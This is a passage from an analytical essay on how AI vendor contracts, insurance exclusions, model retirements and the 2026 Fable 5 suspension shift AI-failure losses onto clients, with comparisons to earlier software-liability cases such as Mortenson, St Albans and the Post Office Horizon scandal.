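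Customers also indemnify providers. OpenAI's customers must cover it against third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the liability cap does not apply. Suppose a policyholder sues the provider over a refused insurance claim and wins $200,000. Under such a clause, the provider can ask the integrator, as its customer, for the $200,000 plus legal costs. Google's terms include a similar indemnity but exclude claims that arise from combining the customer's technology with somebody else's. So even if a court holds a provider liable to a third party, the customer may end up paying, unless the law also prevents the provider from recovering the money from the customer.

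### Are these terms typical?

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack on Stanford Law School's website, compares AI contracts with contracts for online software in general. It uses data on a wider group of vendors from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
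| Caps the client's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises that the vendor will comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack reads the first two rows as a sign that AI vendors are shifting the burden to their customers, but the evidence for that is thin. TermScout gave access to anonymised data from thousands of technology agreements, but the article doesn't give a date, the number of AI contracts or the selection method. If there were only 50 AI contracts, chance could move the 88% figure by about nine points in either direction, more than the seven-point gap. The percentages also don't reflect the size of the caps, so a $10 million cap counts the same as a $10,000 one.

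Chance is less likely to produce the gaps of 25 and 19 points in the last two rows, but an unrepresentative sample still could. Liability caps were already standard before generative AI, and the safest reading is that AI vendors use them about as often as other software vendors do but promise less about what they are selling.

The large providers seem to be more generous than most on intellectual property claims. Only 33% of the AI vendors in Mack's data offer an indemnity for such claims. IPsoft, which sells automation software, does not cover claims that an AI output infringes somebody's rights, and it tells customers that it does not test or verify outputs. A client that buys from an integrator cannot assume that it gets the protection the provider advertises, because the provider made that promise to the integrator.

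### The insurer's loss under two caps

Suppose the integrator caps its liability to the insurer at one year's fees, and the provider caps its liability to the integrator the same way. The integrator then owes the insurer at most $500,000 and can recover at most $100,000 of that from the provider.

| Company | Pays at most | Recovers at most | Bears if both caps are paid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
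| Insurer | $3,000,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Integrator | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Provider | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The insurer bears 83% of the loss and the provider 3%. If the chance of failure is one in ten each year, the provider would pay an average of at most $10,000 a year towards an expected annual loss of $300,000.

This is also the insurer's best case. A cap based on fees already paid is smaller early in the contract, when a new system is perhaps most likely to fail. If both companies pay monthly and the system fails after three months, the caps are $125,000 and $25,000, and the insurer bears at least $2,875,000 of the loss. Google and OpenAI also cap their total liability, so a customer with two failures in a year cannot claim the full amount twice.

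Excluding indirect losses may reduce the payment further. Lawyers broadly call a loss direct if it follows naturally from the breach, and indirect if it depends on the customer's particular circumstances. The boundary is uncertain and differs between legal systems. Suppose the $3 million consists of $300,000 for reopening the files, $400,000 for lawyers, $1.5 million in compensation to policyholders and $800,000 in regulatory penalties. The integrator might argue that only the cost of reopening the files is direct. If it wins, it owes $300,000 instead of $500,000, and the insurer bears the remaining $2.7 million. The exclusion makes no difference if direct losses alone exceed the cap.

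The provider may use the same argument against the integrator. When the integrator tries to recover the money it paid to the insurer, the provider can reply that this is an indirect loss, or that an inaccurate output broke no promise. Either defence, if it succeeded, would reduce the provider's liability from $100,000 to zero.

These exclusions are especially costly for a client that has reorganised around the product. If the insurer has to switch off the agent for six months and hire 40 temporary clerks at the old salary, it loses $1.2 million in savings. Google excludes all lost savings, direct or indirect. Anthropic lists them as an example of indirect loss, so a customer might still argue that its own were direct. An integrator that copies either clause leaves the insurer little chance of recovering the $1.2 million. Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses it causes by suspending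 the service.

Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge. Disputes over this wording may therefore stay out of court, leaving few public rulings that other customers could use to assess how much the clauses protect them.

### What large clients negotiate instead

Large clients that can negotiate have no single market standard to follow. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis to contracts in which a vendor uses AI to produce work for a client, proposes a compromise. The vendor must first fix ordinary defects, and its liability for them can stay under the contract's general cap. Separate or higher caps can apply to named risks such as intellectual property infringement, breaches of confidentiality, data protection failures and regulatory violations.

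A higher cap for regulatory violations would help the insurer recover its $800,000 in penalties. It might not help with the $1.5 million in compensation unless the contract names wrongful refusals as a separate risk. A client that negotiates from a standard list of technology risks could easily miss the failure that matters most in its business.

Morgan Lewis reports that sophisticated clients also ask for testing, measurable accuracy standards and agreed points at which a person reviews the work. These terms address the problem created by "as is" clauses. If the integrator promises that at most 1% of claim refusals will be wrong, the insurer can prove a breach by sampling them. Without that promise, the insurer would have to argue about what a reasonable claims agent should achieve. Vendors avoid guaranteeing particular outcomes and ask for exceptions where the client supplied bad data or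 skipped an agreed review.

Morgan Lewis recommends dividing liability according to control, so that the vendor is liable if the work doesn't meet its specification, and the client is liable for its own data, later modifications and decisions. This works well for software that the client can test on delivery, but less well for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a week, because the agent produces its output and acts on it in the same step. For such an agent, the contract has to specify which refusals a clerk must review, and the client has to employ enough clerks to review them.

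If the integrator has only $1 million in assets, raising its cap from $1 million to $3 million gains the insurer nothing unless someone else, most likely another insurance company, would pay what the integrator can't.

### Can companies insure against AI errors?

Vendors can argue that the client should buy insurance, because the client knows what a failure would cost. In 2025 and 2026, insurance companies began making this insurance harder to get. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, a briefing from the US law firm Honigman, describes changes to several kinds of policy.

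- **General liability** covers injuries to people, damage to property, and certain other wrongs such as defamation. In 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, introduced optional exclusions for 2026 policies. They remove cover for these harms when they arise out of generative AI, and several major insurance companies have adopted them or something similar.
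- **Directors' and officers' liability** covers claims against a company's leaders. Some policies now have an optional exclusion for claims arising out of any use or development of AI, or any disclosure relating to it.
- **Technology errors and omissions** covers companies that sell technology services. These policies often exclude losses from hallucinations, infringement and data disclosed in outputs.
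- **Professional liability** covers mistakes in a client's own line of work. It may exclude claims that arise from relying on another company's AI tool.
- **Cyber insurance** mainly covers data breaches and network security, so it usually leaves out a model that simply gives wrong answers.

The general liability exclusions would hardly affect the insurer's $3 million loss, which is financial and involves no injury or property damage. The insurer would need to claim on its professional liability policy, so that policy's wording matters more. The exclusions could be much more serious for a hospital that uses AI in diagnosis.

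Insurance cover can also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Zorz (2026) interviews David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurance companies. Errors and omissions policies typically cover only claims made during the policy period, which creates gaps after a merger. An insurance company may also refuse payment because of a buyer's statements about its AI governance. For example, a company may have no cover if its application says that a person reviews every refusal but a person actually reviews only one in five.

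Honigman reports that insurers have nonetheless started to sell standalone AI policies and AI additions to existing ones, but that few companies have bought them so far. Its briefing also cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that policies fully covered only about half of those losses. These figures are second-hand, and the briefing doesn't say how large the losses were. They suggest that insurance sometimes covers AI losses, but that clients can't count on it.

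Vendors' insurance has the same gaps, so their promises to cover a client's losses may be uninsured. Honigman therefore advises clients to check whether the vendor's policy covers hallucinations and discrimination, because a certificate of insurance shows only that the vendor has a policy. It also recommends negotiating intellectual property indemnities out of the liability cap, because most agreements cap them. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exclude these indemnities from the cap, so this advice matters more for contracts with integrators.

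Insurance is therefore a weaker argument for caps than vendors suggest, but it is also a weak argument for removing them. If neither side can buy cover, someone has to bear the loss directly, and a large insurer can absorb $3 million more easily than an integrator with $1 million in assets. A provider could absorb it too, but only if failures do not all happen at once.

### Do caps keep prices low?

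Morgan Lewis reports that vendors defend their liability limits by arguing that their fees may be small compared with the damage an error can do. That is a fair point, since the provider in the example earns $100,000 a year and would need to charge about $400,000 if it had to bear the full expected loss of $300,000. Anthropic has customers agree that the limits are an essential part of the bargain. That clause may help the company in a dispute, but it doesn't show how much the limits reduce its prices.

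Providers also face the risk that one fault in a shared model could affect all their customers at once. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers like the integrator and collects $100 million a year from them. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of a $3 million failure each year, the provider can expect roughly 100 failures a year, costing $300 million, and could plan and charge for them. If one fault causes all the failures together, the average cost might be the same, but the provider would face a $3 billion bill about once in ten years. A cap of one year's fees limits what it owes in its worst year to $100 million.

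This is a good reason for some limit on a provider's liability. It is a weaker reason for a low cap on the integrator's liability, because the integrator sells one product for one purpose and knows what a wrongful refusal costs. A low cap reduces the integrator's fee but gives it less reason to test. Suppose the $60,000 of testing from the earlier example cuts the chance of a $3 million failure from 10% to 6%, and the contract makes the integrator liable for failures up to the cap.

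| Cost per year | Cap of $500,000 | Cap of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $0 | $60,000 |
| Integrator's expected payment | $50,000 | $120,000 |
| Insurer's expected unrecovered loss | $250,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $240,000 |

With the lower cap, testing would save the integrator only $20,000 a year, so it does not test. It starts to gain from testing once the cap exceeds $1.5 million, or three years' fees. With a $2 million cap, the integrator's annual costs are $130,000 higher than with the lower cap, and it might raise its fee from $500,000 to $630,000. The insurer would still be $60,000 a year better off than with the lower cap and fee, because its own expected loss falls by $190,000.

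The integrator would need insurance or a wealthier backer to make a $2 million promise credible, and the cost of that could use up the $60,000 gain. It would be cheaper to keep the $500,000 cap, pay the integrator an extra $60,000 to carry out the tests, and give the insurer a right to see the results. That requires an insurer that knows which tests to ask for and an integrator willing to change its standard contract. A small client that buys the same agent online probably has neither, and it will get an untested product at a low price with a low cap.

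## Who pays when a provider changes, retires or withdraws a model?

A liability cap matters only if the client has a claim. When a provider retires a model, raises its price or switches it off, the client usually has no claim, because the contract lets the provider do it. The client pays the resulting costs, such as the insurer's $200,000 of retesting.

### How much notice do clients get?

When a provider retires a model, software that still depends on it stops working. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* documentation page sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but every retirement date it announced in 2026 was 60 to 62 days away.

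OpenAI promises longer notice for its main models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster.

| Models | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, to January 22, 2027 |
| OpenAI's generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months, to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI's specialised and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 3 months, to February 10, 2027 |
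| OpenAI's preview models | Sometimes as little as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: 88 days, to February 1, 2027 |

OpenAI doesn't always seem to give its own minimum notice. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Both look like generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period on its retirement page. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice".

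Clients that fine-tuned one of these models (trained it further on their own examples) have a bigger problem, because their versions will shut down with the original on January 14, 2027. From January 6, OpenAI will also stop them from creating new ones on its self-service platform, so they will have to get the same results some other way.

Users of the ChatGPT app have had even less warning. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced several older models with GPT-5 without notice, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. It restored GPT-4o after protests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's help pages.

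Clients that buy from an integrator depend on it to pass on the provider's warning and act on it. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* tells users of its automation software that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 will fail after that date, and that users themselves need to replace the models.

The length of notice can matter more than the cost of the retest. Suppose the insurer needs four months to retest its claims agent on a new model. With six months' notice, it can finish the $200,000 retest before the old model is gone. If it gets only 60 days, it has to spend about two months either running an agent it hasn't finished testing or doing the work by hand. Forty temporary clerks at the old salary would cost $400,000 for those two months.

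The insurer will also face this choice repeatedly. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it and Claude Opus 4 after about 13 months. For current models, it gives a tentative earliest retirement date, typically a year after release. If the insurer has to retest every 13 months, it spends about $185,000 a year, or a tenth of the $1.9 million that the agent saves it. The insurer can afford this, but it should have budgeted for it as a running cost before signing.

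### What does moving to a new model cost?

The $200,000 figure is invented, and real ones are hard to find. Eddy (2026), in *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price*, interviews two experts who describe the costs without giving amounts. Clients have to rerun old instructions on the new model, look for changes in its answers, and sometimes train it again on their own data. Later they pay to retrain staff and to fix other software that doesn't work well with the new outputs. Eddy reports that these later costs often exceed the cost of the initial move.

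One of the experts, Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC, says that AI makes modernising an application ten times harder, though this is his impression rather than a measurement. More usefully, he says that the cost depends on how the client built its system. If the model sits behind a separate layer of software, the client can replace it with much less disruption than if every procedure relies on one model's particular behaviour. So clients and integrators control part of this cost, although they have to act before they know when the provider will retire the model.

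### When the model changes but its name stays the same

A provider can also change a model without retiring it. The best-known study of this, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers dropped from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Those marks would break a program that expected plain code, though a person would hardly notice them.

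More recent cases are less well measured. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three of its own engineering mistakes. The company reset subscribers' usage limits to make amends. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" for limiting the new model's abilities without telling them, and that the company backed down. Clients can't decide to retest a model if they don't know it has changed.

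Vendors change prices and usage limits more openly. Google is due to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic cut the regular usage limits of its subscription plans by a third as a temporary bonus ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that subscribers on the cheaper plans received a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for Fable 5 based on usage.

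Anthropic's commercial terms let it raise its published prices 30 days after posting the new ones, unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer. It can change the terms themselves on the same notice, or immediately if the law has changed. It can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so the 60 days' notice it gives before retiring a model looks more like company policy than a customer's right.

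Anthropic can suspend a customer's access without advance notice if there is a security risk, the customer breaks the usage rules, the law prohibits the service, or one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts Anthropic off. It can also do so if serving the customer would materially increase its costs. In each case, it accepts no liability for the consequences.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

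Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

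The order didn't require this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same ones. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model.

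Clients mainly lost time for security work. The cybersecurity adviser Camille Stewart Gloster says in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find security flaws in their software and test their defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. Clients that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every place where their software used it. Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, but Greenberg Traurig warned clients to check their policies, promises to customers and industry rules before switching to it.

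The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group on June 26. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after almost 19 days. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services got it back a little later.

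When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The company admitted that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anyone who had tested Fable 5 before June 12 therefore had some reason to test it again.

Compensation seems to have been limited to refunds for some subscribers. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Forbes, reported that people who had upgraded to certain plans between June 9 and 14 could get a partial refund if they cancelled by June 20. This was more generous than Anthropic's usual rule that payments are non-refundable unless its consumer terms or the law provide otherwise (*Request a refund for a paid Claude plan*). Anthropic apologised to customers on June 12 and thanked them for their patience on June 30, but neither announcement offered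 businesses compensation for their losses.

The damage could have been far worse. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have reorganised their work around it, and those still using Opus 4.8 lost nothing. If the order had applied to a model that the insurer's agent had run on for a year, with no tested substitute, replacing the 40 clerks for 19 days would have cost about $125,000, assuming the insurer could find them overnight. A refund of the integrator's fee for those days would have been $26,000, of which the provider's share was about $5,000.

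It is hard to say who should have borne such a loss. The insurer could best have limited it by keeping a second model tested and ready. But only the provider could have made the order less likely, or narrowed its effect by verifying which customers were American. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, which may make another sudden order less likely. Its clients paid nothing for that promise and could not have negotiated it themselves.

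### The hold-up problem

A client that depends on one supplier also has to consider that the supplier might exploit that dependence, though nobody accused Anthropic of suspending Fable 5 for that reason. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once a client has made investments that are useful only with one supplier, the supplier can worsen the terms, as landlords could with Pigou's tenant farmers.

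Oliver Williamson gave the standard account of this danger in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). It depends on how specific the buyer's investment is, meaning how much of its value the buyer would lose by changing supplier.

Probably only part of the insurer's $700,000 redesign is specific to this integrator's product. Suppose $500,000 went on rewriting procedures that would suit any claims agent, and $200,000 on fitting them to the product. Moving to a rival would then cost the insurer $200,000 for new fitting work and $200,000 for testing. The integrator could therefore raise its fees by a total of just under $400,000 before the insurer would save money by leaving, compared with $700,000 if the insurer had to repeat the whole redesign.

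Retiring a model weakens a client's financial reason to stay with the provider. Suppose that testing the agent on a rival provider's model would cost $250,000, compared with $200,000 for the current provider's next model. While the old model is still running, the insurer saves the whole $250,000 by staying. Once the provider retires it, the insurer has to spend $200,000 even if it stays, so staying saves only $50,000. A provider that wanted to exploit clients who can't easily leave would do better to raise the price of an existing model than to retire it. If it doubled the integrator's $100,000 annual bill six months before retirement, the extra $50,000 would still be much less than the cost of moving early.

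Providers have good reason not to raise prices too far on trapped clients, because their published prices also apply to new customers, and an increase sends those customers elsewhere. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July 2026 it kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Individual subscribers can leave in an afternoon, though, so the episode is weak evidence about clients with $400,000 of moving costs. An integrator that negotiates each renewal separately can also charge a trapped client more without driving away new ones.

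Hold-up mostly moves money from one company to another, but it does wider damage when clients expect it and so don't invest. The insurer would buy its agent anyway, because the agent saves it so much. A smaller firm would turn down a $700,000 redesign worth $1 million if it expected its vendor to take more than $300,000 of that gain later. A vendor that wants the smaller firm's business should therefore be willing to promise stable terms, at least if the firm asks before it signs.

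### Should providers keep old models running?

The provider decides when to retire a model, but its customers pay most of the cost. Suppose the models of the invented provider with 1,000 customers like the integrator lasted 24 months instead of 13. Each final client would spend about $100,000 a year on retesting instead of $185,000, and together they would save $85 million a year. Retiring the models early is wasteful if keeping them available would cost the provider less than that, but the provider has little reason to consider its customers' savings.

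The true savings would be smaller, because many clients would move to a better model before they had to. Keeping old models running also costs the provider money. They take up computing capacity that Anthropic wants for new ones, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public. In an email that a customer posted as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons for retiring models. Shortly before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of users chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Neither provider has published what it would cost to keep an old model running for another year, so outsiders can't tell whether the current notice periods are too short.

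One way to find out whether an old model is worth keeping is to charge the clients who want it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date. This suits a large client, but one that would save only $85,000 a year by keeping the model can't pay for much capacity alone. A thousand such clients would struggle to organise a joint purchase, but a cloud company can do it for them. According to an April 2026 copy of its retirement policy, Microsoft keeps generally available versions of OpenAI's models for at least 12 months and gives existing customers six months more.

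Clients can also ask for a fixed version, which the provider promises not to alter while it remains available. On Microsoft's cloud service, they can stay on one version instead of upgrading automatically. A fixed version prevents surprises like the formatting marks of 2023. It might not have prevented the change to Fable 5 in July 2026, because Anthropic made that change in a separate filter, and a provider could reasonably refuse to freeze its safeguards.

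Full reimbursement would be much harder to justify. The provider earns about $108,000 from the integrator in 13 months, so it could not pay for a $200,000 retest without almost tripling its price. Clients that had made their models easy to replace would then subsidise those that hadn't. A fixed credit, due only if the provider retires a model before a promised date, would avoid most of these problems. The client would keep whatever it saved by testing efficiently, and the provider would have a reason to choose its dates carefully.

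*Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* (Walter, 2026) suggests cheaper protections for clients that can negotiate, including notice of material changes, a transition period on the existing version, export of the client's data and settings, and a right to leave if a change substantially affects the business. The right to leave costs a provider little, but it is of little use to a client that has no alternative, so Walter tells clients to make a backup plan before they come to depend on the product.

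### Does the EU's Data Act help?

European law already gives customers some help with leaving a supplier. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, has mostly applied since September 2025 and covers switching between "data processing services", a category designed mainly for cloud computing. A contract can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The old supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Meanwhile it must help the customer and keep the service running. From January 12, 2027, it cannot charge for the switch.

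The Act's definition covers services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with their needs. It doesn't mention AI models, but a model that runs on the provider's servers probably fits, since thousands of customers share the same machines. A provider might argue that it sells text and decisions, and only uses computing to produce them.

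Even if the Act applies, it would save the insurer little, and the insurer would still have to pay for the $200,000 retest. The Act helps customers who choose to leave, but it doesn't oblige a provider to keep a model running or hold its price. A departing customer can take its own data, including its instructions and records, but not the provider's trade secrets, so it would leave without the model. The Act's duty to help customers reach equivalent results with a new supplier applies only to basic infrastructure such as rented servers.

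### Withdrawing a model because it is unsafe

Long notice is a bad idea when the model is dangerous. If a provider learned that a model gave harmful medical advice, six months' notice would mean six more months of that advice. Requiring compensation could also keep a dangerous model in use. If the invented provider owed each of its 1,000 clients $125,000 for a 19-day suspension, the total would be $125 million, more than its annual revenue, and the provider would be tempted to wait for better evidence before acting.

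But a provider that owes nothing for a suspension has less reason to find the danger before release, when clients can still choose another model. And if providers had to pay for ordinary retirements but not for safety suspensions, they would be tempted to cite safety when they retired a model for other reasons. Refunding fees for the days lost seems a reasonable compromise. At $5,000 per customer, it would cost the provider about $5 million, too little to discourage an urgent withdrawal. The insurer would still bear almost all of its $125,000 loss, so it would still need a second model or enough clerks who can assess claims themselves.

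## How did the law treat business software that failed its users?

Software companies were limiting their liability long before AI companies existed, so the courts have already dealt with many of the same clauses. In the United States, a business that loses money because of faulty software has usually had to bear most of the loss itself. English courts have been more willing to consider whether a vendor's cap on liability is fair.

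### Why American buyers usually bore the loss

A US business can sue over faulty software for breach of contract or in tort, which covers wrongs such as negligence and does not depend on a contract.

In contract cases, courts have often applied Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales of goods that nearly every state has adopted. Article 2 automatically adds some promises to a sale, including that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. But it also lets the seller disclaim those promises with wording such as "as is" and exclude liability for losses such as missed profits. A buyer can overcome such an exclusion by showing that it is unconscionable, which is very hard for a business to do.

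The economic loss rule generally prevents a buyer from suing in tort for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a faulty program overheats a machine and burns down a warehouse, the owner can sue in tort for the warehouse. If the program miscalculates the owner's prices and costs it the same amount, the owner can normally sue only under its contract, in which the vendor has probably disclaimed liability for the loss.

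The US Supreme Court gave the standard reasons for the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about defective ship turbines that damaged only themselves. It reasoned that a commercial buyer that accepts a lower price without a warranty has not paid for the protection a tort claim would give it. The court also worried that manufacturers would face unlimited claims, because one broken product can disrupt the business of many people.

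### A building bid that was $1.95 million too low

In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington applied this approach to a construction company that used Timberline's software to prepare bids. In December 1993, while Mortenson was preparing its bid for a hospital project in Seattle, the program displayed the same error message 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the project, then found that it had bid about $1.95 million less than it intended.

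Timberline had described the bug in an internal memo in May 1993, seven weeks before Mortenson ordered the software, and concluded that it did "not appear to be a major problem". Timberline had apparently sent a newer version to some of the customers who ran into the bug. Mortenson learned of the memo only after suing.

The licence limited Timberline's liability to the fee for the software. Timberline had printed the terms on the disk pouches and inside the manuals. Mortenson said it had never seen them, but the court held that it had accepted them by using the program. The court also held that the limit was not unconscionable, which would have required it to be "monstrously harsh" or to shock the conscience. The court was especially unwilling to strike down a standard limit on liability for "an innovative product such as software".

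Both companies could have prevented the mistake. Mortenson could have stopped after the first few error messages and checked the total by hand. But Timberline could have warned every customer for little more than the price of postage, and the cap left it with almost no legal reason to do so. The $1.95 million may also overstate what Mortenson lost, since it might not have won the project with a higher bid.

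### An English council and a £100,000 cap

The computer company ICL supplied St Albans council, in England, with software to run the community charge, a local tax on adults. In December 1989, the software overstated the relevant population by 2,966, or about 3%. The council therefore set the tax too low and paid too much to the county council. ICL's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000.

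The trial judge refused to enforce the limit and awarded £1.3 million. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales agreed with him about the limit but deducted £484,000 that the council had since collected from residents, because they had only paid late what they always owed and so that sum was not a loss. With interest, the council was left with roughly £800,000, or eight times the limit.

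| | Mortenson | St Albans |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability | Licence fee | £100,000 |
| Legal test | Is the limit unconscionable? | Is the limit reasonable? |
| Who has to prove it | Buyer | Vendor |
| Result | Limit enforced | Limit struck down |

The main difference was Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which requires a company that relies on a limit on liability in its own standard terms to show that the limit is reasonable, even when the customer is another business. ICL could not do this. According to a case summary, *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, it had not tried to justify the figure by, for example, the cost of insurance. ICL held £50 million of liability insurance, and the trial judge thought it better placed to carry the loss than the council's residents.

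The council also had a strong contract claim. It had asked bidders for "a firm commitment" to meet all the legal requirements of the new tax. ICL argued that the council had knowingly bought a system still under development and so accepted it "bugs and all", but the court disagreed.

Mortenson might still have lost in England, because later judges gave experienced companies less help. SCL's *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses?* describes a later case, Watford v Sanderson, as a move away from the "high-water mark" of St Albans. The buyer's own terms in Watford contained a similar exclusion, which counted against it. Under English law, a small client that accepts an AI vendor's standard terms may therefore have a better chance of defeating the liability cap than a large client that negotiates.

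### Health records that doctors could not check

Electronic records change how a hospital prescribes drugs, reads test results and hands patients from one shift to the next. The US government spent more than $30 billion on incentives to adopt them under a law passed in 2009. Koppel and Kreda (2009) called vendors of these systems "virtually liability-free" in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*.

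A hold-harmless clause is a client's promise not to hold the vendor responsible, in this case for harm to patients, even when the software is faulty. Vendors justified these clauses with drug law's idea of a learned intermediary, an expert who stands between the product and the patient and is supposed to notice mistakes.

In *HIT manufacturers deserve more liability for medical errors*, Ross Koppel objected that software can create dangers clinicians cannot foresee. Suppose a screen shows a patient's weight in pounds but labels it as kilograms. A doctor who calculates the dose correctly from that number will prescribe more than twice the right amount. If the patient sues and proves negligence, the doctor or the hospital pays. If the court decides the doctor was reasonable to trust the screen, the patient may get nothing from either. Because the injury is physical, the patient can still sue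 the vendor in tort, but must prove that the software was defective.

Evidence for that was hard to get. Koppel reported that most contracts prohibited hospitals from openly disclosing software problems, even to other hospitals with the same product. A hospital that discovered the mislabelled weight could therefore be unable to warn others. Of 11 contracts that reporters obtained in 2015, ten contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public.

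The American Medical Informatics Association called hold-harmless clauses unethical in a position paper covered by CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011). In 2016, Congress passed a law that stopped vendors of certified systems from restricting discussion of safety problems, but it did not ban hold-harmless clauses.

In 2017, the vendor eClinicalWorks agreed to pay the government $155 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle allegations that it had obtained certification for its software by hiding faults. Unlike a single clinic, the government had paid the subsidies, which allowed it to bring the case, and it had investigators who could find out what the company knew.

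### The Post Office's Horizon system

ICL, which lost the St Albans case, also had the contract for Horizon, the new Post Office accounting system that led to the worst software scandal in British history. Fujitsu acquired the contract when it took over ICL in 1998, according to Computer Weekly. Horizon replaced mainly paper accounts in more than 18,000 branches.

Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most Post Office branches, were responsible under their contracts for missing money. Errors in Horizon made their accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters cover these shortfalls, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. One subpostmaster,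 Lee Castleton, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 in a civil court, lost, and had to pay £321,000 in costs on top of the shortfall.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* to the first volume of its report concludes that some employees at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about the errors. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, describes a contract from August 2006 under which Fujitsu would fix Horizon's defects and bear liability for losses they caused. Fujitsu's witness, Paul Patterson, replied that the bugs had never been a secret, and that he did not know whether anybody had told the subpostmasters during their cases.

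If Byrne's description is right, making the vendor liable achieved little in this case. The Post Office had little reason to investigate a shortfall properly, or to claim it from Fujitsu, when it could collect the same money from a subpostmaster. An AI client that can pass its losses to outsiders would have just as little reason to look for faults.

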